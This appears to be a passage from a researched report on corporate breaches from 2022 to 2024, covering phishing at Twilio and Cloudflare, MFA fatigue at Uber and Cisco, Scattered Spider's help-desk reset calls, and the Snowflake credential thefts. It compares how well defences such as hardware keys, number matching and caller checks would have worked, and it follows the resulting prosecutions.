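The attackers often picked companies that could give them a way into others. Group-IB links the campaign to break-ins at Klaviyo and Mailchimp. At Klaviyo, a marketing firm, intruders took personal details linked to cryptocurrency accounts. Mailchimp sent password-reset emails for the cloud company DigitalOcean, so an intruder there could have tried to take over DigitalOcean customers' accounts. Group-IB's list of false addresses also includes imitations of several outsourcing firms, including Sitel and Sykes, through which an attacker had reached Okta in January.

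### How far the comparison supports hardware keys

The same people almost certainly attacked Twilio and Cloudflare. Evidence from the server behind the fake Cloudflare page showed that its operators were also targeting Twilio, and Group-IB found the pages for both companies in a single campaign. The attacks also used the same kind of lure on nearly the same dates, so they are about as close a comparison as real attacks are likely to provide.

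The comparison is limited because the two companies differed in more than their security keys. Twilio's employees received more texts, over a longer period and with links to several false addresses, while Cloudflare had seen no second wave when it published its account. The attackers had also been inside Twilio in June and may have learned something useful. Cloudflare's security team warned everyone within ten minutes, whereas Twilio knew about the texts for weeks before it discovered that they had worked.

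Twilio did not say which second factor its employees were using. After the break-in it gave all of them FIDO2 keys, which suggests that many had not had one, and it noted that attackers in the wider campaign collected one-time codes. The attackers therefore probably used a captured code to get into Twilio, though the company did not confirm this.

Cloudflare's logs are better evidence for the value of security keys than the contrast with Twilio, because they show attackers with correct passwords failing at the key requirement. Without that requirement, the fast response might not have been enough. Blocking the phishing page on company devices did not necessarily protect employees who opened it on their own phones, and 47 minutes passed between the first reports and the password resets. The team suspended affected accounts as it found them during that time, but attackers could have used a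 captured code within seconds.

The attack tested only part of what a FIDO2 key can do. The false page collected a typed code and, as far as the published descriptions show, could not request a signature from a key. Cloudflare's case therefore shows that a stolen password is of little use where every application requires a key. The attack did not test a key against a page that forwards the real site's challenge for it to sign, although the FIDO2 design should stop that too. Attackers now use automatic relays in this kind of campaign. Since July 2026, Okta has observed texts that lead to relay pages, which steal session tokens along with credentials.

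Other evidence from the period supports the same conclusion, but it also has limits. Okta said the same attackers had targeted its employees several times and failed because of its "strong authentication policies", but did not say what these were. Cloudflare said it had seen no successful phishing since it introduced keys, though it may have missed some attacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board's finding in favour of FIDO2 keys covers far more cases, including 0ktapus, but it is not wholly independent because the Board also drew on Twilio's report.

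Cloudflare credited two things besides the keys, one of which was its own products. Its Access service requires a key even for older applications that were not built to use one, and keeps a central record of sign-ins. Its Gateway service blocks malicious addresses and helped the team see who had opened the false page. Cloudflare sells both services, so it had a commercial interest in crediting them. Its point about older applications is still credible, because the Board found that many organisations struggle to adopt stronger sign-in methods, and a single application that accepted only a password would have let the attackers in.

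The other was what the company calls a "paranoid but blame-free culture". Cloudflare encourages employees to report anything suspicious, even though more than 90 percent of reports turn out to be harmless, and it did not reprimand the three who had entered their passwords. This probably explains much of why it responded so quickly. An employee who expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet about a mistake, which delays the security team in resetting the password.

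After the attack, Cloudflare also decided to restrict access to web addresses less than a day old and to refuse sign-ins from unknown VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. Hardware keys protect only the sign-ins that require them, and in November 2023 attackers entered some of Cloudflare's systems using stored credentials that worked without a key.

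## Uber, September 2022: repeated sign-in prompts

On 15 September 2022, the ride-hailing company Uber discovered an intruder in its internal systems. He had a correct password, and Uber's second factor was an approval request, which a contractor accepted after repeated prompts. Less than two months earlier, Cloudflare's hardware keys had stopped attackers who also had correct passwords. Uber attributed the attack to someone affiliated with Lapsus$, and a jury later found that Arion Kurtaj had carried it out. Uber and the attacker both described the break-in publicly, but their accounts differ on points that affect which safeguards would have helped.

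### What Uber confirmed

Uber's *Security update* (2022), whose main account dates from 19 September, reports that malware had infected an Uber contractor's personal device and exposed their Uber password. Uber thought the attacker had probably then bought the password on the dark web. The attacker repeatedly tried to sign in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. This initially blocked access, but the contractor eventually accepted a request.

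From there the attacker got into several other employees' accounts, which gave him elevated permissions in tools including Slack and G-Suite, Google's email and office software. He posted a message in a company-wide Slack channel. It began "I announce I am a hacker and Uber has suffered a data breach", according to The Irish Times' *Uber investigating breach of its computer systems* (2022), and called for higher pay for drivers. He also changed a network setting so that some internal sites displayed a graphic image.

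Uber blocked or reset the affected accounts, shut down many internal tools, replaced the keys to many of its services and froze changes to its code. Its apps kept running. The company said its monitoring had helped it identify the problem quickly, but did not say whether the monitoring had raised an alarm before the attacker announced himself on Slack.

Uber also did not say how many requests the contractor received, over what period, or why they accepted the last one.

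### What the attacker claimed

The attacker talked to reporters and security researchers within a day of the break-in, and several versions of his story appeared. The Irish Times, carrying a New York Times report, said he texted a worker, posing as corporate IT, and persuaded them to hand over a password. Vice's *The Uber Hack Shows Push Notification 2FA Has a Downside* says he already had the password and sent several approval requests, which the employee ignored or refused. He then wrote on WhatsApp that he worked in Uber's IT department and needed the employee to grant him access. The Jerusalem Post's *Uber hacked by teen who annoyed employee into logging them in* adds that he sent requests for over an hour before making contact, and that he told the employee to accept one to make them stop. An Associated Press report, WHYY's *After serious breach, Uber says services operational*, says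 he posed as a fellow worker and sent text messages until the employee gave him a sign-in code.

These reports don't corroborate one another, because they all trace back to the attacker or to people who had talked to him or seen his screenshots. Uber later contradicted two details, saying that the attacker probably bought the password and that the contractor approved a request instead of reading out a code. Uber neither confirmed nor denied the message from a supposed IT worker. Sign-in logs would not show a WhatsApp conversation, so Uber could have learned of it only from the contractor or the attacker.

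The message is plausible, however. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard of a few cases in which attackers of this kind posed as help desk staff in chat messages and encouraged employees to approve requests. The flood of requests gave the contractor a real problem, and the message from the supposed IT worker would have offered a way to end it.

### Why repeated requests work

CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) gives "push bombing" as another name for MFA fatigue. A simple calculation illustrates how repetition can help an attacker. Suppose that each request has a 2 percent chance of approval and that the requests are independent, so that the answer to one has no effect on the next. The employee then turns down any single request with probability 0.98, and all fifty with probability 0.98 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 0.36. The attacker gets in about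 64 percent of the time:

chance of at least one approval = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 0.64

The 2 percent is an assumption, but it is not far from a published figure. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that in Microsoft's studies, about 1 percent of users accepted a simple approval request on the first try, where "simple" means the user did not have to enter a code from the sign-in screen. At 1 percent per request, at least one of fifty independent requests would be accepted about 39 percent of the time.

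Real requests to one person are not independent, so the 64 percent could be too high or too low. Suppose two employees in a hundred accept every request and the other 98 never accept any. The average chance per request is still 2 percent, but fifty requests to a randomly chosen employee succeed only 2 percent of the time, because anyone who refuses the first request will refuse the rest. An employee may also become suspicious after ten requests and report them. But they may instead get tired and accept the eleventh to make the requests stop, or receive a persuasive message that changes their mind. The 64 percent therefore illustrates how quickly small chances can add up, and is not an estimate of how often these attacks work.

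Independence is a more realistic assumption when an attacker has many employees' passwords and sends each person one request. With 100 passwords and Weinert's 1 percent approval rate, the attacker would get at least one approval about 63 percent of the time, and each employee would see only a single unexpected request.

A flood of sign-in requests aimed at one person is easier to notice. Okta's *Everything is Yes* says such attacks are noisy, leaving an unusual number of failed approvals in the sign-in logs. Even one refused request can be a warning. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), a Western Australian government advisory, relays CISA's advice to investigate refusals, because the system asks for the second factor only after accepting the first. Each request that Uber's contractor refused was therefore evidence that someone else had the password. Uber did not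 say whether the contractor reported any of them.

Companies can tell employees to refuse unexpected requests and report them, but Okta's *MFA fatigue growing security concern* (2022) argues that this puts too much of the burden on people who are trying to do their jobs. Okta blamed a lack of systems designed to stop the attacks early, rather than user behaviour or weak MFA. Okta sells MFA, so it had an interest in defending it. NIST no longer accepts simply approving a prompt, so it evidently sees a weakness in the method.

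### Number matching and limits on requests

Number matching replaces the single tap with a number that the employee must read on the sign-in page and type into the app on their phone. When an attacker starts the sign-in, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so an employee who only wants the requests to stop doesn't know what to type. A guess at a two-digit number would be right about once in a hundred tries.

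The identity provider can limit repeated requests by pausing them or blocking the sign-in after a few are refused or unanswered. In the illustration above, a limit of five would reduce the attacker's chance from 64 percent to about 10 percent. It would not help against an attacker who sends one request to each of many employees, and a patient attacker could spread his attempts over several days. Rachel Tobac, a social engineering specialist who spoke to Vice, recommended combining number matching with limits and alerts. The alerts should cover repeated requests and not just failures, according to Smarter MSP, a trade site for IT service providers. An alert for failures alone could miss an employee who refuses five times and then accepts, because the sign-in succeeds.

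Number matching fails if the attacker can talk to the employee. The attacker starts a sign-in, reads the number from the screen and asks the employee to type it in, perhaps claiming that IT needs this to fix the flood of requests. A later test with a cloned voice also defeated number matching. A relay page can get around it without a call by showing the employee the number from the real sign-in page. CISA (2022) therefore recommends number matching as an interim measure for organisations that cannot yet adopt phishing-resistant authentication.

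Whether number matching would have protected Uber therefore depends on why the contractor accepted the request, which Uber did not address. If the contractor accepted it out of weariness or by mistake, number matching would probably have kept the attacker out. If the attacker posed as an IT worker and persuaded the contractor to accept, he could have given the contractor the number in the same conversation. A limit on sign-in requests might have helped in that case by removing his excuse for making contact, though he could have invented another.

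### The same method at Cisco, May 2022

The network equipment maker Cisco had suffered a similar break-in four months earlier. Cisco itself reported that the targeted employee was contacted personally, whereas at Uber only the attacker described such contact. According to Cisco Talos (2022), the company's threat research group, the employee had saved their Cisco password in the Chrome browser, which copied it to their personal Google account. The attacker took over that account and obtained the password. The employee then received approval requests and, over several days, calls from people with various accents who claimed to represent support organisations the employee trusted. The employee eventually accepted a request.

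The attacker immediately enrolled several new devices as second factors, so he no longer needed the employee's approval. He then obtained administrator rights and signed in to many systems, which alerted Cisco's response team. After the team removed him, he tried for weeks to get back in, mainly by guessing that employees had changed only one character of their passwords when Cisco made everyone reset them.

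Cisco (2022) said in its official statement that the incident had not affected sensitive employee information. Cisco Talos reported that the attacker had copied employees' authentication data from Active Directory and one folder of non-sensitive files. Authentication data can help an attacker sign in as other employees, so the official statement is true only if "sensitive" is defined narrowly. Cisco Talos found no evidence that the attacker had reached critical systems, such as those for product development or code signing.

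The password leaked from a personal device at Uber and a personal Google account at Cisco, neither of which the company managed. Cisco Talos recommended limiting which devices employees can enrol and blocking access from unknown devices. These measures could have made a single approved sign-in prompt much less useful to the attacker.

### How one accepted request led to the rest of Uber's systems

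The approval gave Uber's attacker a contractor's access. The Stack's *Uber hacker claims access to its AWS, SentinelOne, GDrive, Duo and more* quotes him as saying that he then found scripts in a shared network folder, one of which contained an administrator's username and password for Thycotic. Thycotic was Uber's privileged access management system, which stores the credentials that administrators use for other systems. With that login he could extract secrets for Uber's sign-in services, its Amazon cloud and its Google accounts, according to a statement quoted in Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2022).

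Ducklin (2022), in *UBER HAS BEEN HACKED, boasts hacker*, compared the two stages to getting into a castle's courtyard and then finding instructions for entering the keep. The password in the script was so valuable because it opened the system where Uber kept its other powerful passwords. Keeping administrators' credentials in one system makes their use easier to control and monitor, but an intruder who enters that system as an administrator may obtain all of them at once.

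Uber did not mention the script. KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022) presents it as established, but the only public evidence is the attacker's statements and screenshots. One screenshot appeared to show administrator rights in Uber's Amazon cloud, and another showed the management page of its security software. An ordinary contractor is very unlikely to have had both kinds of access, so the attacker must have found stronger credentials. That fits Uber's statement that he used other employees' accounts to gain elevated permissions, but it does not prove that he found the credentials in the script.

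Researchers who had seen the screenshots told the Associated Press that the attacker had full access to cloud systems holding source code, financial records and customer data such as driver's licences. Uber said it had found no sign that he had accessed customer data stored with its cloud providers, the systems that run its apps, or its databases of card numbers and trip histories. It said he had downloaded some Slack messages and had accessed or downloaded information from an invoice-management tool. Both accounts may be true, because he could have had administrator rights to a database without opening it. The attacker told Vice that he had wanted user data but settled for corporate data, which supports Uber's version. Still, Uber's investigation was unfinished, and the company had concealed an earlier theft of data from 57 million accounts for more than a year.

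He also reached Uber's dashboard at HackerOne, a service through which outside researchers report security flaws. Uber said it had fixed every flaw in the reports he could have read, but did not say whether it had done so before he gained access. Any flaw still unfixed at that point would have given him another way into Uber's systems, even after the company reset the passwords.

If the attacker's account is right, Uber needed a separate remedy for each of the two stages. A FIDO2 key at sign-in would have stopped him from using the bought password, but a bribed employee or an intruder with a stolen session token could still have found the administrator's password in the script. Removing that password would not have kept the attacker out of the contractor's account, but he would have had to find another way to gain wider access. Cisco's attacker gained wider access with no reported use of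 a password in a script.

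## Scattered Spider's calls to help desks, 2023–2025

The attackers who breached Uber and Cisco had an employee's password but still needed that employee to approve the sign-in. Scattered Spider's callers often avoided this step by asking the company's help desk to replace the second factor. If the help desk agreed, the real employee received no approval request and might not notice anything until the account stopped working.

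### From first enquiry to reset

In the July 2025 update to their advisory, the FBI and CISA describe a series of calls by Scattered Spider. The group first looks for an employee with useful access, using business websites to work out people's roles. It collects personal details from social media, leaked databases and commercial intelligence tools. The first calls are meant only to find out what the help desk requires for a reset. In further calls, to employees as well as the help desk, the group gathers whatever information it still lacks. It asks for a new password or for MFA on a different device only after it has this information.

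Each call is hard to recognise as part of an attack. Real employees also ask how resets work, and a different agent may take the later call requesting one. A help desk that records enquiries under the employee's name may notice a pattern.

After the reset, the group installs legitimate remote-control programs and searches for backups, VPN instructions and documents showing where credentials are stored. It copies source code and code-signing certificates, and sometimes encrypts the victim's servers for ransom. Its members read the company's chat and email to see whether anyone has noticed them, and they join the company's incident-response calls, as Lapsus$ did. They also create accounts for invented employees, backed by fake social media profiles, so they may still have access after the company closes the account it knows about.

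### Administrators' accounts

At the end of August 2023, Okta warned in *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) that several American customers had reported calls asking their help desks to reset every second factor on the accounts of Super Administrators, who have the highest permissions in a company's Okta tenant. The attackers seemed to have the passwords already, or a way to interfere with the password check through Active Directory, so they needed only to remove the second factor.

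A Super Administrator can change the sign-in rules. The attackers gave other accounts higher privileges, reset other administrators' authentication factors and in some cases removed the requirement for a second factor.

They also connected their own identity provider to the company's. Companies use this feature, called inbound federation, to let employees of a newly acquired firm, for example, keep their existing sign-in. The company's identity provider then accepts sign-ins approved by the other provider. Because the attackers ran the other provider, they could sign in as Ana, the employee in the earlier example, and open her applications without her password or key. The FBI and CISA say this access survived password changes, though by July 2025 they had not identified it as a current technique of the group.

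Okta recommended stricter checks on callers and also advised companies to prevent help desk staff from resetting administrators' authentication factors. A company can enforce this through permissions, so that a caller who deceives an agent still can't get an administrator's factors reset. Because there are few administrators, the company can use a slower recovery procedure for them.

Okta also advised companies to grant the most powerful roles only when needed and with a second person's approval, and to raise an alert when someone resets all of a user's authentication factors. Okta sells some of the features it recommends, but companies can limit a help desk's permissions with any identity provider.

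### MGM Resorts, September 2023

Within weeks of Okta's warning, attackers broke into the casino and hotel company MGM Resorts. *2023 cybersecurity incidents lead to Nevada Gaming Control Board changes*, a report by the Las Vegas television station KTNV, says that they used social engineering and that MGM shut down its hotel and gaming systems when it spotted them. Slot machines stopped working and guests could not get into their rooms. Part of this disruption therefore came from MGM's attempt to protect its data. It is unclear how long the attackers had been inside before MGM spotted them.

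MGM's chief executive, Bill Hornbuckle, gave an early estimate in 2023 that the attack would probably cost about $100 million before insurance payouts, and said that insurance covered it. The company maintains that it never paid a ransom.

The evidence that the attack on MGM began with a call to the help desk is indirect. *Okta cross-tenant impersonation*, by the security firm Expel, identifies the method in Okta's warning as the one used against MGM, and that method starts with such a call. Expel sells detection of these attacks, and its account is weaker evidence than a report from MGM's own investigation would be.

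### Clorox and its contractor, August 2023

Clorox, which makes household products, has described its help-desk calls in much more detail in a lawsuit against Cognizant, the IT services firm that ran its help desk from 2013 to 2023. Clorox filed the suit in California on 22 July 2025, according to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). The following account of the calls is Clorox's allegation, not a court's finding.

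Business Today (2025) reports that the attacker made two calls, posing as the same employee in both. In the second, he said he was having trouble with the VPN, and the agent reset the employee's Okta password. According to CPO Magazine, Clorox provided a transcript of a call on 11 August 2023 with its claim. In its complaint, as quoted in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, Clorox describes the agents' conduct as "no authentication questions asked".

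Once inside, the attackers reset second factors, changed the phone numbers that received sign-in codes, switched off security tools and copied sensitive files, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Clorox shut down its systems, paused manufacturing and processed orders by hand for weeks. The company, which as the plaintiff has a reason to estimate high, puts the damage at $380 million, with more than $49 million for repairs and most of the rest for lost sales.

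Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. SecurityWeek also quotes Cognizant calling Clorox's internal security "inept". In this reply, Cognizant disputes the extent of its duties but not what its agent said on the phone. That does little to answer the main allegation, because checking who is calling is part of running a help desk. Cognizant's point about internal security is stronger, since one reset password should not be enough to halt a manufacturer. Weak internal controls may have contributed to the damage even if Clorox is right about the calls.

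The procedure that Clorox says Cognizant ignored was not very strong. According to Cognitive Business News, agents had to direct employees to a self-service password tool or confirm the manager's name and the employee's user ID. After a reset, they had to email both the employee and the manager. A well-prepared attacker could have learned the name and the ID before calling. The email to the manager might have been more useful, because the reset did not give the attacker access to the manager's mailbox. If the allegations are true, the case shows what can happen when an agent skips a check, but not whether the check would have stopped the attacker.

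Several news reports named Scattered Spider as the suspected attacker, according to CRN. The date also fits Okta's warning, which lists internet addresses the attackers used between 29 July and 19 August. Okta did not name the customers concerned.

### Marks and Spencer and Transport for London

In 2025 attackers stole data from the British retailers Marks and Spencer (M&S), Co-op and Harrods and tried to extort money from them. *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) links the attacks to Scattered Spider and says the group often impersonates employees to deceive help desks, but this description of its usual method doesn't show how it entered M&S. *M&S to face shareholder grilling over cyber attack recovery* (Armstrong, 2026) reported more than a year after the attack that shareholders were preparing to ask whether the company had made a meaningful recovery.

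The attack on Transport for London (TfL) is better evidence because two of the attackers pleaded guilty. A senior officer of Britain's National Crime Agency told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that the attackers got partial credentials for TfL employees from criminal marketplaces, then asked for the second authentication factor to be reset. The officer did not say whom they asked, but it was presumably the help desk. They needed several attempts. Each failed attempt could have warned TfL, as each refused prompt could have warned Uber, provided that staff recorded and compared them.

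The attackers got into Transport for London's (TfL's) systems on 31 August 2024, and TfL discovered them the next day, according to CTV News. They kept gaining higher levels of access until 3 September, when TfL cut off all remote access and disconnected its systems from the internet. Trains and buses kept running, but 148 systems stopped working, including the booking service for disabled passengers. The attackers took the contact details of about seven million customers.

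The repairs at Transport for London (TfL) cost about £25 million, excluding protection against future attacks, according to the judge's sentencing remarks in *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026). The National Crime Agency's *Two sentenced for hacking Transport for London* gives £29 million for losses and recovery, and TfL claims another £10 million in lost income. Prosecutors said that a shutdown of the whole network could have cost up to £56 billion. The judge called this "highly speculative" because the shutdown didn't happen and the attackers hadn't intended it, but the agency repeated the figure the following day.

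### Why technology firms are exposed too

Few of these victims were technology firms, although by Clorox's account the help desk agent who complied with the caller worked for one. A reset changes a record at the identity provider, so it works the same way whether or not the company is a technology firm, even if every employee has a FIDO2 key. But the attacker can reach different things afterwards. The source code and signing certificates that the FBI and CISA list among the group's targets are more valuable at a technology firm than at a retailer.

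Few of the best-known victims are technology firms, but this is also weak evidence that such firms resisted attacks. The security firm Flashpoint found that Scattered Spider picks one sector and attacks many companies in it over a short period, according to The Hacker News' *Scattered Spider Hacker Gets 10 Years, $13M Restitution* (2025). In mid-2025 the group was targeting retailers and airlines. The list of victims may therefore reflect which sectors the group chose more than how well each sector was defended.

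### What a help desk can check

The FBI and CISA recommend phishing-resistant authentication, offline backups and training against deceptive calls, but their list of mitigations doesn't include a procedure for checking a caller's identity. Any such procedure also has to work for employees who really are locked out.

Suppose a help desk receives 10,000 reset requests a year, five of them from attackers, and a new identity check wrongly rejects 2 percent of real employees. The check will turn away about 200 employees and at most five attackers. Help desk staff will learn that a caller who fails the check is probably genuine, and they may start to make exceptions.

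**Personal questions** are the easiest identity check for employees to complete, since answering takes a minute and needs no equipment, but they are also the easiest to defeat. Scattered Spider collects the answers before it calls, and may get some of them from the help desk itself. A leaked answer such as a date of birth stays useful because the employee cannot change it. Internal facts such as a manager's name or a staff number are little better, since many colleagues and contractors know them.

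**Calling back** means the agent hangs up and dials the number in the company's records. This stops a caller who only knows facts about the employee, as long as the agent doesn't accept a new number from the caller. It fails if the attacker has already changed the number in the records or taken it over through a SIM swap, which the FBI and CISA say the group often does before it calls. It also doesn't reach many honest callers, because a lost phone is a common reason to need a new second factor. Unless they had given the help desk another number in advance, they would have to wait for a replacement SIM card.

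A **manager's approval** is a much stronger check than asking for the manager's name, because the attacker must also deceive or impersonate a second person. The agent has to contact the manager using details from the company directory. If the caller puts the "manager" on the line instead, the check is worthless, and a familiar voice proves little now that software can imitate voices. An attacker who already controls the manager's account can approve the request. Managers may also approve requests out of habit, particularly if they receive many. Waiting for a manager can take hours at night or across time zones.

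On a video call, the agent can compare the caller's face with an identity document and a photograph in the company's records. Besides personal details, an attacker then needs a forged or stolen document and must resemble the photograph or alter the video image. A photograph from a public profile is a poor reference, since the attacker can copy it onto a forgery. Agents also need training to recognise false documents. An honest employee needs a working camera, a document and a few minutes, and may object to showing a passport to a contractor in another country.

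Okta recommended combining visual checks with the line manager's approval before a reset, according to the journalist Arielle Waldman. The combination is useful because an attacker with a forged document still needs the manager's approval, and one who controls the manager's account still has to pass the visual check.

**Requiring employees to appear in person** for a reset stops attackers who work only by phone. An impostor could still come to the office with a forged document, and a dishonest employee could still approve the reset. But IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists, points out that physical attacks are much harder to carry out on a large scale. An attacker in another country can phone fifty companies in a week but can visit only a few, and risks arrest at each one.

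TfL used this method as an emergency measure after the attack, when it made all 27,000 employees come to an office to reset their passwords. In normal times, only people who had lost their access would need to travel, but someone who works far from any office could still lose a day of work. A company could reserve the method for administrators and others with access to its most valuable systems, and let a trusted colleague at another site do the check.

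### Recovery under NIST's rules

The NIST recovery methods described earlier tend to rely on proof that a caller cannot obtain by research. A code saved in advance, for example, is secret and random, so it avoids the weaknesses of personal questions, but the employee has to keep it somewhere other than the phone or laptop she might lose.

Calling back is similar to sending a code to an address on file and has the same weakness if the attacker controls the phone number. A video or in-person check could count as verifying identity afresh if it were thorough enough. Clorox's alleged procedure of confirming a manager's name and user ID would not fit any of the named methods, so it would need the documented risk analysis that NIST requires for other methods. An accurate analysis would have had to mention how easily outsiders can find the name and user ID.

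The emails that Clorox says it required resemble NIST's notice to the account holder. Such a notice helps only if it reaches the real employee through a channel the caller does not control.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) covers people who sign in to government systems, so it does not automatically bind a casino or a manufacturer. NIST published the final text in July 2025, almost two years after the attacks on Clorox and MGM.

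### The prosecutions

On 16 July 2026, a London court sentenced Owen Flowers, 18, and Thalha Jubair, 20, to five and a half years each for the attack on TfL. The maximum sentence in this case was 14 years. Both had pleaded guilty on 22 June, the day their trial was due to start. According to the prosecutors' announcement, CPS's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each*, they are believed to be the first hackers successfully prosecuted under the most serious section of Britain's Computer Misuse Act. The judge found that they had acted mainly out of "selfish bravado". Flowers had broadcast the attack's progress to a small audience and recorded videos of it, which police found on his computer.

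Flowers' sentence includes ten months for attacks on two American healthcare providers, which he was carrying out when police came to arrest him on 6 September 2024.

Jubair still faces charges in the United States. According to *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026), prosecutors there allege that he and others carried out 120 intrusions affecting 47 American organisations between May 2022 and September 2025, and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms. His guilty plea in London does not prove these allegations.

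A separate American case concerns attacks between September 2021 and April 2023. The victims included technology and cloud communications firms, but the attackers got in with phishing texts, not calls to help desks, according to Help Net Security's *Scattered Spider hacker pleads guilty to stealing $8 million in cryptocurrency* (2026). One defendant, Noah Urban, was sentenced in August 2025 to ten years in prison and ordered to repay $13 million. Tyler Buchanan, from Scotland, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was later sentenced to six years. He was the fifth defendant in the case to go to prison, according to the Swedish news site Realtid's *Flyttade telefonnummer till egna SIM-kort*.

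The cases over MGM and the British retailers are less advanced. Police have arrested at least six people over the MGM attack, aged between 15 and 25 at the time. KTNV reported in 2026 that their cases were still going through the courts. One is a teenager from Illinois whom prosecutors may charge as an adult. In July 2025, British police arrested four people over the attacks on M&S, Co-op and Harrods. In April 2026, Help Net Security still described them only as people the authorities consider responsible.

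The National Crime Agency says its action against Flowers and Jubair "effectively halted" Scattered Spider's criminal activity, though others may keep using the name. It cites Microsoft's confirmation that the arrests had materially weakened the group. But seven months after the pair's arrest in September 2025, Help Net Security wrote that the group was still operating and that new members were replacing those arrested. Realtid reports that Group-IB describes Scattered Spider as several smaller groups that share tools and methods but often work independently. If so, the arrests could have stopped one group without much affecting the others.

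Earlier contact with the police had not stopped either man. Flowers had refused a programme meant to steer young hackers towards legal work, and was on bail over ransomware attacks on American companies when he attacked TfL. Jubair was serving an 18-month youth rehabilitation order. He was very probably the unnamed 17-year-old sentenced with Arion Kurtaj in 2023, because Infosecurity Magazine links the order to Lapsus$ and CTV News reports that he had a juvenile conviction over attacks on Nvidia. The City of London Police now supports a proposed court order that would restrict which devices and online services such offenders may use.

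## Snowflake's customers, 2024, and other thefts of stored credentials

In 2024 a small group stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data in the cloud. The attackers signed in with correct passwords, some of which infostealer malware had copied more than three years earlier. They did not have to deceive anyone during the attack, whereas Scattered Spider's callers had to talk a help desk agent into a reset and Uber's attacker needed a contractor to approve a sign-in.

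### Old passwords that still worked

Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, first learned of the thefts in April 2024 from intelligence about stolen database records that investigators later traced to a Snowflake customer, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Mandiant published its findings on 10 June. The attackers signed in with stolen usernames and passwords through Snowflake's ordinary sign-in page or its command-line program. The accounts required no further authentication, so the attackers could look up which users and roles existed and then copy the data. Mandiant wrote that the campaign's impact did not come from "any particularly novel or sophisticated tool, technique, or procedure".

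By then Mandiant and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that their data might be exposed. Duo, which sells MFA, said the attackers had entered the Snowflake accounts of more than 100 customers. The Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*, which announces a guilty plea in August 2026, says that the group compromised the data of at least 165 customers. It dates the attacks from February to October 2024, but the earliest activity in Mandiant's report was on 14 April, so the group had probably been at work for two months before the first intrusion Mandiant could date.

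The Stack reported, citing Mandiant's findings, that credentials for at least 79.7 percent of the accounts the attackers used had already been exposed. The oldest exposure dated from November 2020, and TechRepublic's *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* notes that passwords of that age still worked. Mandiant found hundreds of Snowflake customers' credentials that infostealers had taken since 2020. The malware included Redline, which Lapsus$ had used, and Vidar and Raccoon Stealer, which Scattered Spider used.

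Mandiant attributed the break-in to exposed credentials at every organisation that hired it to investigate, but those were only some of the 165, and it did not trace every theft to an infostealer. The passwords for the roughly 20 percent of accounts with no known earlier exposure may have been stolen recently, or in infections that Mandiant's sources had missed.

Some of the infected computers belonged to contractors, who also used them for games and pirated software. A contractor who helps several companies with Snowflake may sign in to all their accounts from one laptop, often with administrator rights, so a single infection can expose every client. The clients may have had no security software on that laptop and no way to learn of the infection. Okta had the same difficulty in January 2022, when it depended on Sitel to investigate a computer that Sitel owned.

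### The three missing safeguards

Mandiant found that the accounts typically had no MFA and used passwords that nobody had changed since they were stolen, sometimes years earlier. The customers also had no network allow list, which limits connections to chosen internet addresses, such as the company's offices or VPN.

MFA would have made the biggest difference. Even text-message codes would have forced the attackers to use a SIM swap or a phishing attack for each account. They had no evident need to do that while they could log in to so many accounts with only a password.

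Changing a password helps only if the company does it after the theft and from a clean computer, because an infostealer still on the laptop can copy the new password too. NIST tells services not to make users change passwords on a schedule, but to force a change when there is evidence of theft, so a company following those rules has to find out about the theft first. Mandiant recommended monitoring for exposed credentials, which means searching for the company's accounts in the collections of stolen credentials that criminals trade. Some of the passwords used in the attacks had been in such collections for years.

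A **network allow list** blocks connections from any address that isn't on it, even if the attacker has a password or session token. It can be awkward to maintain for contractors who work from home, and it fails if the attacker can operate a contractor's computer. The Snowflake attackers signed in from their own machines, so a list would probably have stopped them.

### What the group took

The largest known loss was at AT&T. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the group stole call and text records of more than 100 million customers. AT&T said in July 2024 that most of the records covered May to October 2022. They showed which numbers had been in contact, but not the content of calls or texts. Such records can still reveal a person's family, doctor or sources. The group used the records of a government official, and of relatives of a former official, to demand more money from a company it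 had already extorted.

Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, told American regulators in May 2024 that it had found unauthorised activity in a cloud database and that a criminal was selling what he claimed was its customers' data. Sellers using the name ShinyHunters claimed to have data on 560 million customers, a number Live Nation did not confirm. The group also tried to extort LendingTree, Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* lists the bank Santander among the victims.

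According to the Justice Department, the conspirators received more than $2.5 million in ransoms, and the victim companies lost more than $9.5 million, or about $58,000 each if spread over 165 companies. Clorox claims much more for one intrusion, $380 million, because it is suing for sales lost after a shutdown, whereas the thieves copied data from Snowflake's customers, who could mostly go on working. The Justice Department's loss figure leaves out losses to the people whose data the group stole, who number at least 100 million.

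### The prosecutions

Connor Moucka, a 26-year-old Canadian, pleaded guilty on 5 August 2026 to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy. Canadian police had arrested him in October 2024, and Canada extradited him in July 2025. A judge is due to sentence him on 27 October 2026. He faces at least two years in prison for the identity theft and up to 30 years on the other counts.

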